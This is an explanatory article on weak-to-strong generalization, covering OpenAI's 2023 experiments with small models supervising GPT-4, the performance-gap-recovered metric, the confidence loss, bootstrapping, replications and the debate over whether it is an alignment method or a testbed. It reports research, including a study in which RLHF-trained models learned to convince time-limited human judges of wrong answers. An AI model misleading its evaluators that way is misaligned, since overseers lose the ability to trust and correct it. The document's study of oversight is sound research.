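# Weak-to-strong generalization as a solution to superalignment or as a testbed for studying it

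## The problem of supervising stronger models, and how the experiment imitates it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than its teacher. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. They were working on what OpenAI called superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors to do what people want. Since no such systems existed to test, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They then measured how much of its own ability the large model showed after training on the small model's labels.

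### Why human feedback weakens

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not readily follow instructions. In finetuning, they train the model further, for a much shorter time, on examples of a particular task or of the behaviour they want.

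Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main way of finetuning an assistant. In the version described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first finetune the base model on demonstrations. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant until its responses score higher with the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model takes the place of people because human judgments are expensive. What the assistant learns in the last step therefore depends on the human comparisons. If people prefer a wrong answer because it looks right, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce more of them.

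None of this does much harm as long as people can tell good output from bad. In a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns showed a short piece of code that doubles its input. Anyone who programs can see what it does. He said this lets people tell whether the assistant behaved well, though it doesn't make the assistant behave well.

As a contrasting case, the paper describes a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. They could still rate the assistant's work and train it on those ratings, but the ratings would no longer track these qualities. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear how a model finetuned under such supervision will behave where nobody can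 check it.

There is already some evidence of this weakness with much less capable models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After ordinary RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, the rate at which they approved wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors. The study does not measure how much worse supervision would be if the supervisor could not follow the work in any amount of time.

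An AI model has since written a million lines of code for a real project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun, his software for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. The change added 1,009,272 lines after eleven days of work. Sumner asks how anyone reviews a change that large. He relied on an existing test suite with about a million checks and on separate instances of Claude that he set to look for faults. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all of which his team has fixed.

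Length alone, then, does not prevent supervision. A translation is correct if it behaves like the old program, and people had written tests for that behaviour beforehand. Burns and colleagues worry about the case where there is no old program to compare against, and human judgment is the only standard but is not good enough.

### A small model in place of the human

Researchers cannot test that case today. Burns pointed out in his talk that the superhuman models do not exist, and that nobody would know how to measure their alignment if they did. Most earlier work either studied the future problem through theory and toy examples or experimented with humans supervising current models. Those experiments give real data but leave out the difficulty, since the humans can still follow most of what the models do.

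Burns and colleagues reproduce this gap in ability at a lower level, using two models. A small model, the weak supervisor, stands in for the human, and a larger model, the strong student, stands in for the superhuman system, although it is itself still below human level. They compare the gap they want to study to the one between a third-grade-level supervisor and a twelfth-grade-level student. Their models are base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself.

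Leaving humans out makes the experiments fast and cheap to run, and researchers can use any pair of models and any task with known answers. Having those answers is also convenient. Researchers call these correct labels ground truth, and they have them for today's tasks but would lack them for tasks that no human can evaluate. Burns and colleagues say openly that they use ground truth for scientific purposes and that the future supervisor would not have it.

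Burns and colleagues want the supervisor to elicit knowledge the student already has, rather than teach it new material, which a weaker supervisor could not do. For example, they suppose that a model that can write a complicated program should also have some internal grasp of whether the program does what the user asked for. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which question the student should answer, and labels with a fair number of mistakes might be enough for that. They present this as an intuition, and the experiment tests how far it holds.

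### The three training runs

One example task is to label proposed answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. For tasks of this kind, the researchers split the training examples into two halves and proceed as follows.

1. They finetune the small model on the first half, with ground truth labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, which it has not seen before. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
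2. They finetune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student.
3. They finetune the large model again from its base state, this time on ground truth. The performance of the resulting model is the strong ceiling.

The researchers then give all three models the same test and score their answers against ground truth. The supervisor has to label examples it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it could repeat correct answers from its training, and its labels would overstate its ability. In the main experiments, the label errors are mistakes a small model makes when it tries to do the task, rather than errors the researchers insert.

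The third run provides a ceiling to compare the student's score against. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a student that gets 72% right is close to the best the large model can do or far below it. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling as the large model "applying its full capabilities to the task". That is a loose reading, since a different way of training might get more out of the same model.

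From the three scores they calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 85%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 25 points over its supervisor, so the PGR is 12/25, or 0.48. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the student scored 55%, worse than its supervisor, the PGR would be negative: −5/25, or −0.2.

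PGR doesn't show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling is. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 62% give a PGR of 0.5, slightly higher than in the first example, even though the student beats its supervisor by only one point. PGR also doesn't show how many mistakes the student makes. On a test of 1,000 questions, the student in the first example, with a PGR of 0.48, gets 280 wrong, while the same model trained on correct labels gets 150 wrong.

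Two of the three runs use ground truth, and so does the scoring. If humans were supervising a superhuman model, they would have no ground truth for training a ceiling or scoring the results. An audience member at Burns's talk asked how anyone would then know that the model had generalized as its supervisors intended. Burns suspected that researchers could estimate the quality of the generalization without labels, for instance by checking whether several very different ways of generalizing fit the training data equally well, in which case they should trust none of them. He left most of that to future work.

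### Whether the student should copy its teacher

Burns told the same audience that he had conflicting intuitions about what the second run would produce.

The student may copy its supervisor's errors because naive finetuning, the plain version of the method, trains it only to predict the weak labels, and a wrong label counts as much as a right one. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that fit the labels perfectly would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. The risk is greatest when the mistakes follow a pattern that is easy to learn. If a supervisor tends to accept long answers, for example, the student can learn to do the same while learning the task. Similarly, a future superhuman model might learn to predict what a human would say about an answer, even though it could report whether the answer is right.

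What the student learned in pretraining works against this. If the student already represents the difference between correct and incorrect answers, that difference accounts for most of the weak labels, and in a short finetuning run the student may learn to rely on it before picking up the supervisor's particular mistakes. The student cannot pick up some mistakes at all, because they follow no pattern.

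Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes in a simplified setting, where they trained only a linear classifier on top of a model's internal representations. In one version, the student could by construction reproduce everything its supervisor did, and it improved on the supervisor very little. In the other, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as in the first version, and the student did substantially better than its labels. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as on how often it makes them.

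Later theory has made parts of this precise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses a linear-regression model in which the student filters out the teacher's noise but stays limited by the parts of the problem that the teacher cannot represent. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks and find conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so when the teacher's error falls tenfold, the student's falls a hundredfold. With other target functions, or a different point at which training stops, the improvement is smaller or absent. The stopping point also matters in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), because a student that trains for too long overfits to the weak labels.

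A shortage of data may have a similar effect. In one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student have the same capacity and learn by the same rule, but the student still cannot reproduce the teacher exactly because it sees only a limited number of labeled examples. The mathematics in all four papers concerns systems far simpler than GPT-4. It shows that a student can beat its teacher and offers several possible reasons, but it does not establish which of them applied in OpenAI's experiment.

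The students generally beat their supervisors but stayed below the ceiling, by margins that varied a good deal from task to task.

How to interpret this result depends on the experiment's purpose. The second run may be an early trial of a method that people will one day use to align a superhuman model. They would finetune the model on their own imperfect labels, with an improved version of the same technique, and it would do what they meant. Or the small and large models may only be stand-ins, and the three runs a way to compare techniques for a problem that nobody faces yet. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, contains language that fits both readings. It introduces "a new research direction for empirically aligning superhuman models", and it also calls the setup a simple analogy that researchers can study today. Did OpenAI offer this work as a way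 to align superhuman AI, a way to study the problem, or both?

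## What the 2023 experiments found

To become a method for aligning superhuman AI, weak-to-strong training has to recover most of the performance gap on tasks that matter for alignment. In the 2023 experiments, it came fairly close on ordinary language tasks with the help of an added training term. It did much worse at predicting which responses people prefer, the task RLHF depends on.

### The models and the tasks

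Burns and colleagues had models of many sizes, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so they could keep the same supervisor and compare students of different sizes. All the models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data.

Most of the tasks came from 22 public natural language processing (NLP) datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice science question became several items, each asking whether one of the answers was correct. The researchers balanced the datasets so that guessing would score about 50%. The supervisor's labels on these tasks were probabilities, such as 0.6 for "correct", instead of a plain yes or no.

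The chess experiments used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model reads the moves played so far and has to write the best next move. The supervisor's label is a single move, with no indication of how likely it is to be right. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so chess was not new to the models.

The remaining task was reward modeling, with data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The model receives two responses to the same request and predicts which one a human rater preferred. "Ground truth" here means the rater's choice, even if it was mistaken. The researchers did not train an assistant against these reward models, so the experiment covers only one step of RLHF.

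The researchers repeatedly checked their student models against ground truth while developing their methods, which can make a method look better than it is. To limit this, they kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets out of development.

### Naive finetuning

The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every pairing. The size of the gain and the effect of widening the gap between the two models both varied by task.

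On language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because future students will be larger.

In chess, by contrast, the performance gap recovered (PGR) for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. PGR could be above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors.

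On the preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version published at a machine learning conference in 2024.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives three different figures for how much of the performance gap the student recovers on language tasks when that gap is widest. In the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. A later passage puts the median for the smallest supervisor and the largest student at about 25%, and an appendix gives around 20%. The GPT-2-level model may not be the smallest supervisor, but all three passages report roughly 80% once the confidence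 loss is added, so they probably describe the same pair. Depending on the starting figure, the confidence loss added about 30 percentage points or between 55 and 60.

### Overfitting to the weak labels

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes along with the task. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on new questions often rose and then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the training data. Accuracy usually kept rising when the gap was small. This overfitting set in sooner than the usual kind, in which a model memorizes its training examples, often over several passes.

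Burns and colleagues also counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the test questions. A student that made no mistakes would agree with it on exactly those 70%. If the two agree on 80%, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's wrong answers. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

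The researchers also tried stopping training at the point where the student began to get worse, which they found by comparing the student with the correct answers during training. A human supervising a superhuman model couldn't make that comparison, so they call this kind of early stopping "cheating" and use it only to measure how much overfitting hurts performance. On the preference data, it raised PGR by around 5 percentage points. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with a legitimate rule that stops according to held-out weak labels.

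The main results for naive finetuning do not depend on cheating. The experiments used the legitimate early-stopping rule on language tasks and no early stopping on chess and preference data.

### The confidence loss

Early stopping limits how long the student learns from the weak labels. The auxiliary confidence loss instead changes what the student learns when it disagrees with them. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and this one has two parts:

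L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that answer x is correct, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 or 0. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. When α is 0, the formula gives naive finetuning.

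Together, the two parts pull the student toward a target that is a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2. Naive finetuning pulls the student toward 0.6, so it may come to accept an answer it would have rejected. With the weighted average, the student's 0.2 rounds to 0, and an α of 0.5 gives a target of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the student can keep rejecting the answer. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.15, and training makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement.

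The loss term that reinforces the student's own answers does so whether they are right or wrong. The method therefore needs a student that is already more accurate than its supervisor where the two disagree. Burns and colleagues raise α from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the weak labels at first.

They also move the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch round up to 1. This relies on knowing that about half of the answers are correct, which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. The adjustment usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

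With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. As intended, students trained with the loss copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. They also gained less from cheating early stopping, which uses ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and on some datasets it had no effect or reduced performance.

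In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues placed the resulting student "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" on language tasks. GPT-4 therefore performed far better than GPT-2, but still like a model one or two generations older than itself. The researchers added that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

On chess puzzles, student models did well when the supervisor was close to their own size and badly when it was much smaller. Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which learns from them and then labels new puzzles for the next, until the chain reaches the largest model. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

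A made-up example shows why this could help. Suppose the first supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the next three models would solve 35%, 50% and 65% if they learned from correct answers. If each step has a PGR of 40%, the three models reach 26%, about 36% and about 47%. If the last model instead learned directly from the first supervisor, with a PGR of 5%, it would reach only about 22%.

Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, especially for larger students. Accuracy levelled off under naive finetuning as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. The researchers point out that PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from bootstrapping.

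The lack of improvement on reward modeling is a problem for bootstrapping's intended use in alignment. The long-standing idea is that people would align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and continue from there. Each model in the chain passes its mistakes to the next, and Burns and colleagues leave open whether repeated training on model-made labels would eventually degrade the students.

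### Generative finetuning

For reward modeling, the researchers tried to make the task more familiar to the student before training it on any weak labels. They took the ChatGPT comparison data, removed the ratings, and trained the base model to predict the text of the conversations. The text included the responses that raters had ranked worst, so it should not have revealed which responses people preferred. They then finetuned the student on the weak labels as before.

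The extra step also helps the ceiling model, which learns from correct labels. Burns and colleagues therefore applied the step to that model too, because comparing the student with the old ceiling would have overstated the student's progress. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points against the higher ceiling.

With "cheating" early stopping, which uses the correct answers to decide when to stop training, performance gap recovered (PGR) reached about 30–40%. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes this as competitive with the results on language tasks and chess, but it can't be obtained without those answers. The conversations may also have helped the student indirectly, because humans or stronger models had written some of the responses.

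Most of the other methods the researchers tried failed. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. Several standard techniques meant to reduce overfitting made no clear difference. The researchers did not tune all of these methods carefully, so some might work better than these results suggest.

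### What PGR leaves out

A student with a PGR of nearly 80% can still make many errors. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student with a PGR of 80% scores 84%, so it gets 160 of 1,000 questions wrong.

PGR doesn't show which 160 questions the student gets wrong. The supervisor in this example makes 400 mistakes. One student might correct 240 of them and add none of its own, while another corrects 300 but gets 60 questions wrong that the supervisor had right. Both have a PGR of 0.8. If the task is to decide whether code is safe to run, a student that approved every program containing one particular kind of vulnerability would be worse than one that made the same number of scattered mistakes, because someone who knew about the pattern could exploit it.

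Average performance can also improve without any progress on the hardest questions. Burns and colleagues finetuned models only on easy chess puzzles, using correct answers, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. The models did better overall than without finetuning, but about the same or slightly worse on the hardest puzzles. People would most need a superhuman model's help with hard cases.

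PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before finetuning. In chess, some students of very weak supervisors scored below the same model without finetuning. Such a student can have a positive PGR even though training on the weak labels made it worse.

PGR can also exceed 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an increase in PGR from 7.19% to 120.50% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervising a 70-billion-parameter one. The student's accuracy rose 6.3 points, from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about 5.6 points, which is why PGR rose so much. The result also shows that finetuning on correct labels does not always produce a model's best performance.

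### Replications on open models

OpenAI released its code, but the preference data was proprietary, and the published graphs number the language datasets instead of naming them. Other researchers have therefore used the same design with other models and compared broad patterns.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. It trained them on OpenAI's 22 language datasets, a second version of one of them, and two others. It used the weak labels, not the correct answers, to decide when to stop training. It measured performance by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On four datasets all the models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to measure. PGR was positive on all of the other 21.

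The remedies did less well. The team used a trained student to relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Two other methods used a simple classifier built on the student's internal representations. One dropped the tenth of the examples where the weak labels disagreed most with the classifier, and the other trained students on the classifier's answers instead of the weak labels. Both did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Two variants of the confidence loss were not convincingly better than naive finetuning.

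Only the confidence loss itself looked promising. It beat naive finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the jump to nearly 80% in OpenAI's experiment, because EleutherAI's two models are much closer in size. The team estimated where such a pair would fall on OpenAI's graph, and the loss made little difference there too.

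Naive finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the ceiling would come from what the model learns from correct labels, and no better elicitation method could close it. The 2023 experiments can't show whether this is the case or whether the right method had not yet been found.

A wider gap did not reliably make the confidence loss more useful in later work. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used OpenAI's code to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three of the original datasets. They compared two supervisors, GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, and obtained these PGRs:

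| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SciQ (science questions) | GPT-2 | 46% | 61% |
| SciQ (science questions) | Qwen 1.8B | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | GPT-2 | 4% | −11% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | Qwen 1.8B | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions) | GPT-2 | 21% | 27% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions) | Qwen 1.8B | 21% | 21% |

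On BoolQ, the confidence loss improved the student's accuracy with the stronger supervisor but reduced it with the weaker one, GPT-2. GPT-2's labels were 64.9% accurate, and naive finetuning on them produced a student that was only slightly better, at 65.9%. The confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy to 62.2%, below its supervisor's, possibly because the loss reinforces the student's own predictions and these were little better than the labels.

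As a different remedy, Lang and colleagues train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. It labels the questions it expects to get right, and they use adjusted weak labels for the rest. This beat the other methods in all six comparisons, with PGRs between 15% and 71%. But they needed correct answers from other datasets to train the predictor. The method would carry over to superhuman models only if a predictor trained on questions people can check still worked on questions they can't.

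Other results on the confidence loss are also mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight benefit with GPT-2 models on a harmlessness dataset. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) measured the trustworthiness of students with up to a billion parameters and found that results tended to get worse as the loss received more weight. Both studies used small students, for which OpenAI had also found little benefit.

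Strengthening the supervisor does not always help. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models to produce better labels. This improved results for some supervisor-student pairs, and PGR exceeded 100% when GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large. But students much larger than their GPT-2 supervisors did not improve, even though the supervisors had become more accurate. The kind of mistakes supervisors make may partly explain this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated weak-to-strong training with newer open models and found larger gains on tasks where supervisor and student were less similar.

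The gap is still hard to close with more recent models. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week refining four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap with a pair of small Qwen models.

Replications outside OpenAI have therefore reproduced the basic effect, but not the large improvement from the confidence loss. None of them used a gap as wide as OpenAI's widest, so the figure of nearly 80% still comes only from the original experiment.

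*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, 2026) provides newer evidence about where the effect comes from. It tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Early in pretraining, students did not generalize beyond their supervisors. The ability appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on, which fits the idea that weak labels draw on knowledge the student already has.

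## Problem, phenomenon or technique: what the term names

In Yao's experiments with checkpoints, weak-to-strong generalization is a result that occurs when a student outperforms its supervisor. Other researchers use the term for the experimental setup, or for the training methods they test in it. Each use comes with a different claim, and evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

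### Three uses of one term

Burns and colleagues use separate names for the problem, the phenomenon and the techniques. The "weak-to-strong learning problem" is how a weak supervisor can oversee a much smarter model. People supervising a superhuman model would be one instance of this problem, and a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 is another. They introduce the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for the phenomenon of a student model outperforming its supervisor. When they discuss plans for alignment, they refer to methods that should increase this generalization as weak-to-strong techniques.

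An aircraft engineer similarly has to distinguish the wind tunnel, which reproduces some of the conditions of flight, from the lift they measure in it and the wing they may eventually build.

Later authors often use the same term for several of these things. The theoretical paper *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) uses it to mean that a strong model surpasses its supervisor. EleutherAI describes the setup as a simulation of people giving imperfect training data to a superhuman model. Lang and colleagues call their training method a "superalignment framework".

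In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) call weak-to-strong generalization an "empirical verification framework for superalignment techniques", which makes it a testbed. But they also write of "weak to strong generalization techniques", which they sort into two classes. Methods in the first class train the strong model directly on the weak labels, and methods in the second have the strong model correct the labels first. In a simplified statistical model, they prove that both kinds of method keep some error however much data they have, while an idealized procedure, which may be impractical, does not. This result counts against those techniques, but researchers could still use the setup to compare better ones.

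*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in all three senses, first for a phenomenon, then for a framework in which a weak model simulates human supervision, and finally for an approach that could lead toward superhuman models. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also mixes senses. It describes weak-to-strong generalization as a research direction aimed at designing learning algorithms, but also describes its own experiments as following the weak-to-strong generalization "protocol".

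### Whether an analogy can also be a method

One participant on an online forum for alignment researchers called this mixing a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where a program needs another. OpenAI had first presented the work as an analogy, but people later discussed it as a method that could be combined with others.

Part of the disagreement is over what "scalable oversight" means. Some researchers use the term for the whole challenge of getting good behaviour from an AI when people can grade only some of its work, or grade it badly. On that definition, OpenAI's pair of models is a small-scale version of the scalable oversight problem, and any training method that helps the student is a scalable oversight method. Others reserve the term for methods that improve the supervisor's judgments, for example by having another AI point out errors. Weak-to-strong training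 doesn't fit this narrower definition, because it uses the supervisor's imperfect labels as they are and tries to change what the student learns from them.

The participant asked whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique and what such a technique would be. They also asked why a strong model that is not deceptive should be trained on a weak model's labels when it could produce the labels itself.

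Another participant replied that the term names a research area and a phenomenon, both within scalable oversight. Researchers in this area study how a strong student learns what a weaker teacher is trying to demonstrate. An alignment technique would have to specify how people give the demonstrations and how the student uses them. The participant thought the weak teachers should eventually be people. A weaker AI that people trust might generate some useful training data, but developers shouldn't rely on that alone.

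By this standard, the confidence loss and bootstrapping are both techniques. The loss is a specific change to the training objective, and bootstrapping is a specific sequence of training runs. Developers could apply either with people as the first supervisors, whether or not it would work.

Bootstrapping also makes it harder to separate the analogy from the method. In the original bootstrapping plan, people align only the first model in the chain, and weaker AIs then supervise stronger ones. The small model in the experiment can therefore represent a weaker AI supervisor as well as a person. Burns and colleagues also mention a use for today's models, since developers could avoid much of the expensive human labeling if GPT-3-level supervision were enough to align GPT-4.

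The question about honest models is harder. Even if people take the small model's place, one can still ask why they should label anything instead of putting their questions to the strong model.

Burns and colleagues tried something close to this on seven language tasks. They prompted base models with a question, either alone or after five examples with correct answers. Most models did poorly, but for the largest ones, prompting with five examples often worked about as well as finetuning on correct labels. When the examples used a weak model's answers instead, the largest students matched or beat naively finetuned students. Finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better.

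On these tasks, a very capable model needs few labels. Burns and colleagues doubt that prompting will keep working this well, partly because the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining. They also point out that a prompted base model writes a plausible continuation of the text, so it may give the answer a person would have given. A model that nobody has trained to give its best answer may therefore fail to do so without any intention to deceive. Finetuning should push it to give that answer, and even flawed labels may help.

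There is some evidence that finetuning a model on weak labels makes the right answers easier to find in its internal representations. The researchers trained a linear classifier to read the answers off a base model's representations, and it was right 72% of the time on average. When they finetuned the model on weak labels first, the classifier reached 78%. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The researchers still needed correct labels to train the classifier in both cases.

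### Better labels or better generalization

In a blog post, Ansh Radhakrishnan regards weak-to-strong techniques and scalable oversight as approaches to the same problem, and thinks researchers should mix them freely. He uses scalable oversight in its narrow sense, and adds that it should make the supervisor more capable than the system it oversees.

In one of his examples, a person asks a model to criticize two of its responses, then records which one they prefer and how confident they are. The criticism is there to improve this label. Developers then train a reward model, either on all the comparisons with an added confidence loss or only on those where the person was confident. In another example, a person splits a task into parts and delegates them to copies of a language model. A stronger model learns to imitate this arrangement from labels with added noise, in the hope that it won't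 merely learn to simulate its supervisors.

Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight can also be used together without being merged. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests training a model with scalable oversight, then evaluating it with a reward model trained on human labels using a weak-to-strong technique. If the two disagree, developers have a reason to investigate. The same post says that using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks nobody can evaluate is, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization".

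Jin and colleagues built a hybrid in which a weak model criticizes a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. The weak model had 3.8 billion parameters and the strong model had 14 billion. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

These figures compare revised answers with first answers, so they don't separate the value of the criticism from the value of a second try. The researchers also gave the model sixteen attempts at each IFEval question and counted the question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% without criticism and 90.8% with it, but it still solved 88.0% when they deliberately reused criticism that had made an answer worse. To train the strong model, Jin and colleagues keep only criticism that leads to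 a correct answer, and they need ground truth to check this.

Radhakrishnan's main practical proposal is to test both approaches the same way. Researchers would choose a task with known answers, withhold those answers from the training method, and see which method gets the best performance out of the strong model. A weaker language model could substitute for the human. He also proposes a separate test for models that actively work against their overseers.

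He also explains why researchers have usually studied the two approaches separately. A supervisor has to follow basic instructions before it can take part in a debate or use a critique, and a GPT-2-level model can't follow them. Better supervisors are closer in ability to the models they supervise, at least among the models that existed when he wrote, so there is a smaller gap to study.

Burns and colleagues likewise say that their setup can be used to compare scalable oversight methods with methods based on generalization. Such a comparison could show that AI-assisted supervisors do much better than the confidence loss or similar weak-to-strong techniques. The setup would then have been useful even though those techniques did worse.

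### What would count against each claim

The claim about the phenomenon is the easiest to test. Jeon and colleagues trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 kinds of corruption, the strong model trained on those labels did worse than the weak model. Weak-to-strong generalization is common, but it can disappear when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar material.

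A candidate solution has to work when people supervise a superhuman model, which nobody can test yet. Even good results in today's experiments can't show that it will work, though poor results make success less likely.

A testbed fails if its rankings of methods don't carry over to the real problem. If method A beats method B when a small model supervises a large one, A should also beat B when people supervise a superhuman model. The margin may change, and both methods may even be too poor to use. Burns and colleagues set a comparable standard, that results in a good setup should be qualitatively similar to future ones. They suggest checking this by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. As a weaker check, they propose that the research would seem to be on the wrong track if its findings never proved useful for current models.

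The confidence loss failed on ChatGPT preference data, which is a serious problem for a technique that might one day align an assistant through RLHF. That failure does not discredit the setup as a testbed, because researchers learn little from a testbed in which every method succeeds. There would be reason to doubt the testbed if, with human supervisors, the loss gave no benefit on the kinds of task where it had looked excellent, or worked very well on the kinds where it had failed.

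Bootstrapping would fail as a solution if a chain of models that began with human labels stopped reflecting what people wanted before it reached a superhuman model. In chess, bootstrapping worked better than training in one large jump. The testbed would fail if that advantage did not appear in comparable tasks with human supervisors.

The word "comparable" hides a difficulty. The confidence loss was the best method on language tasks and bootstrapping was the best in chess, so the 2023 experiments gave no single ranking that could carry over. Jeon and colleagues later tested both methods on other data, with these accuracies:

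| Data | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet photographs, familiar to the supervisor | 54.9% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| Three image datasets, unfamiliar (average) | 45.6% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| Amazon reviews, familiar | 67.7% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 68.3% |
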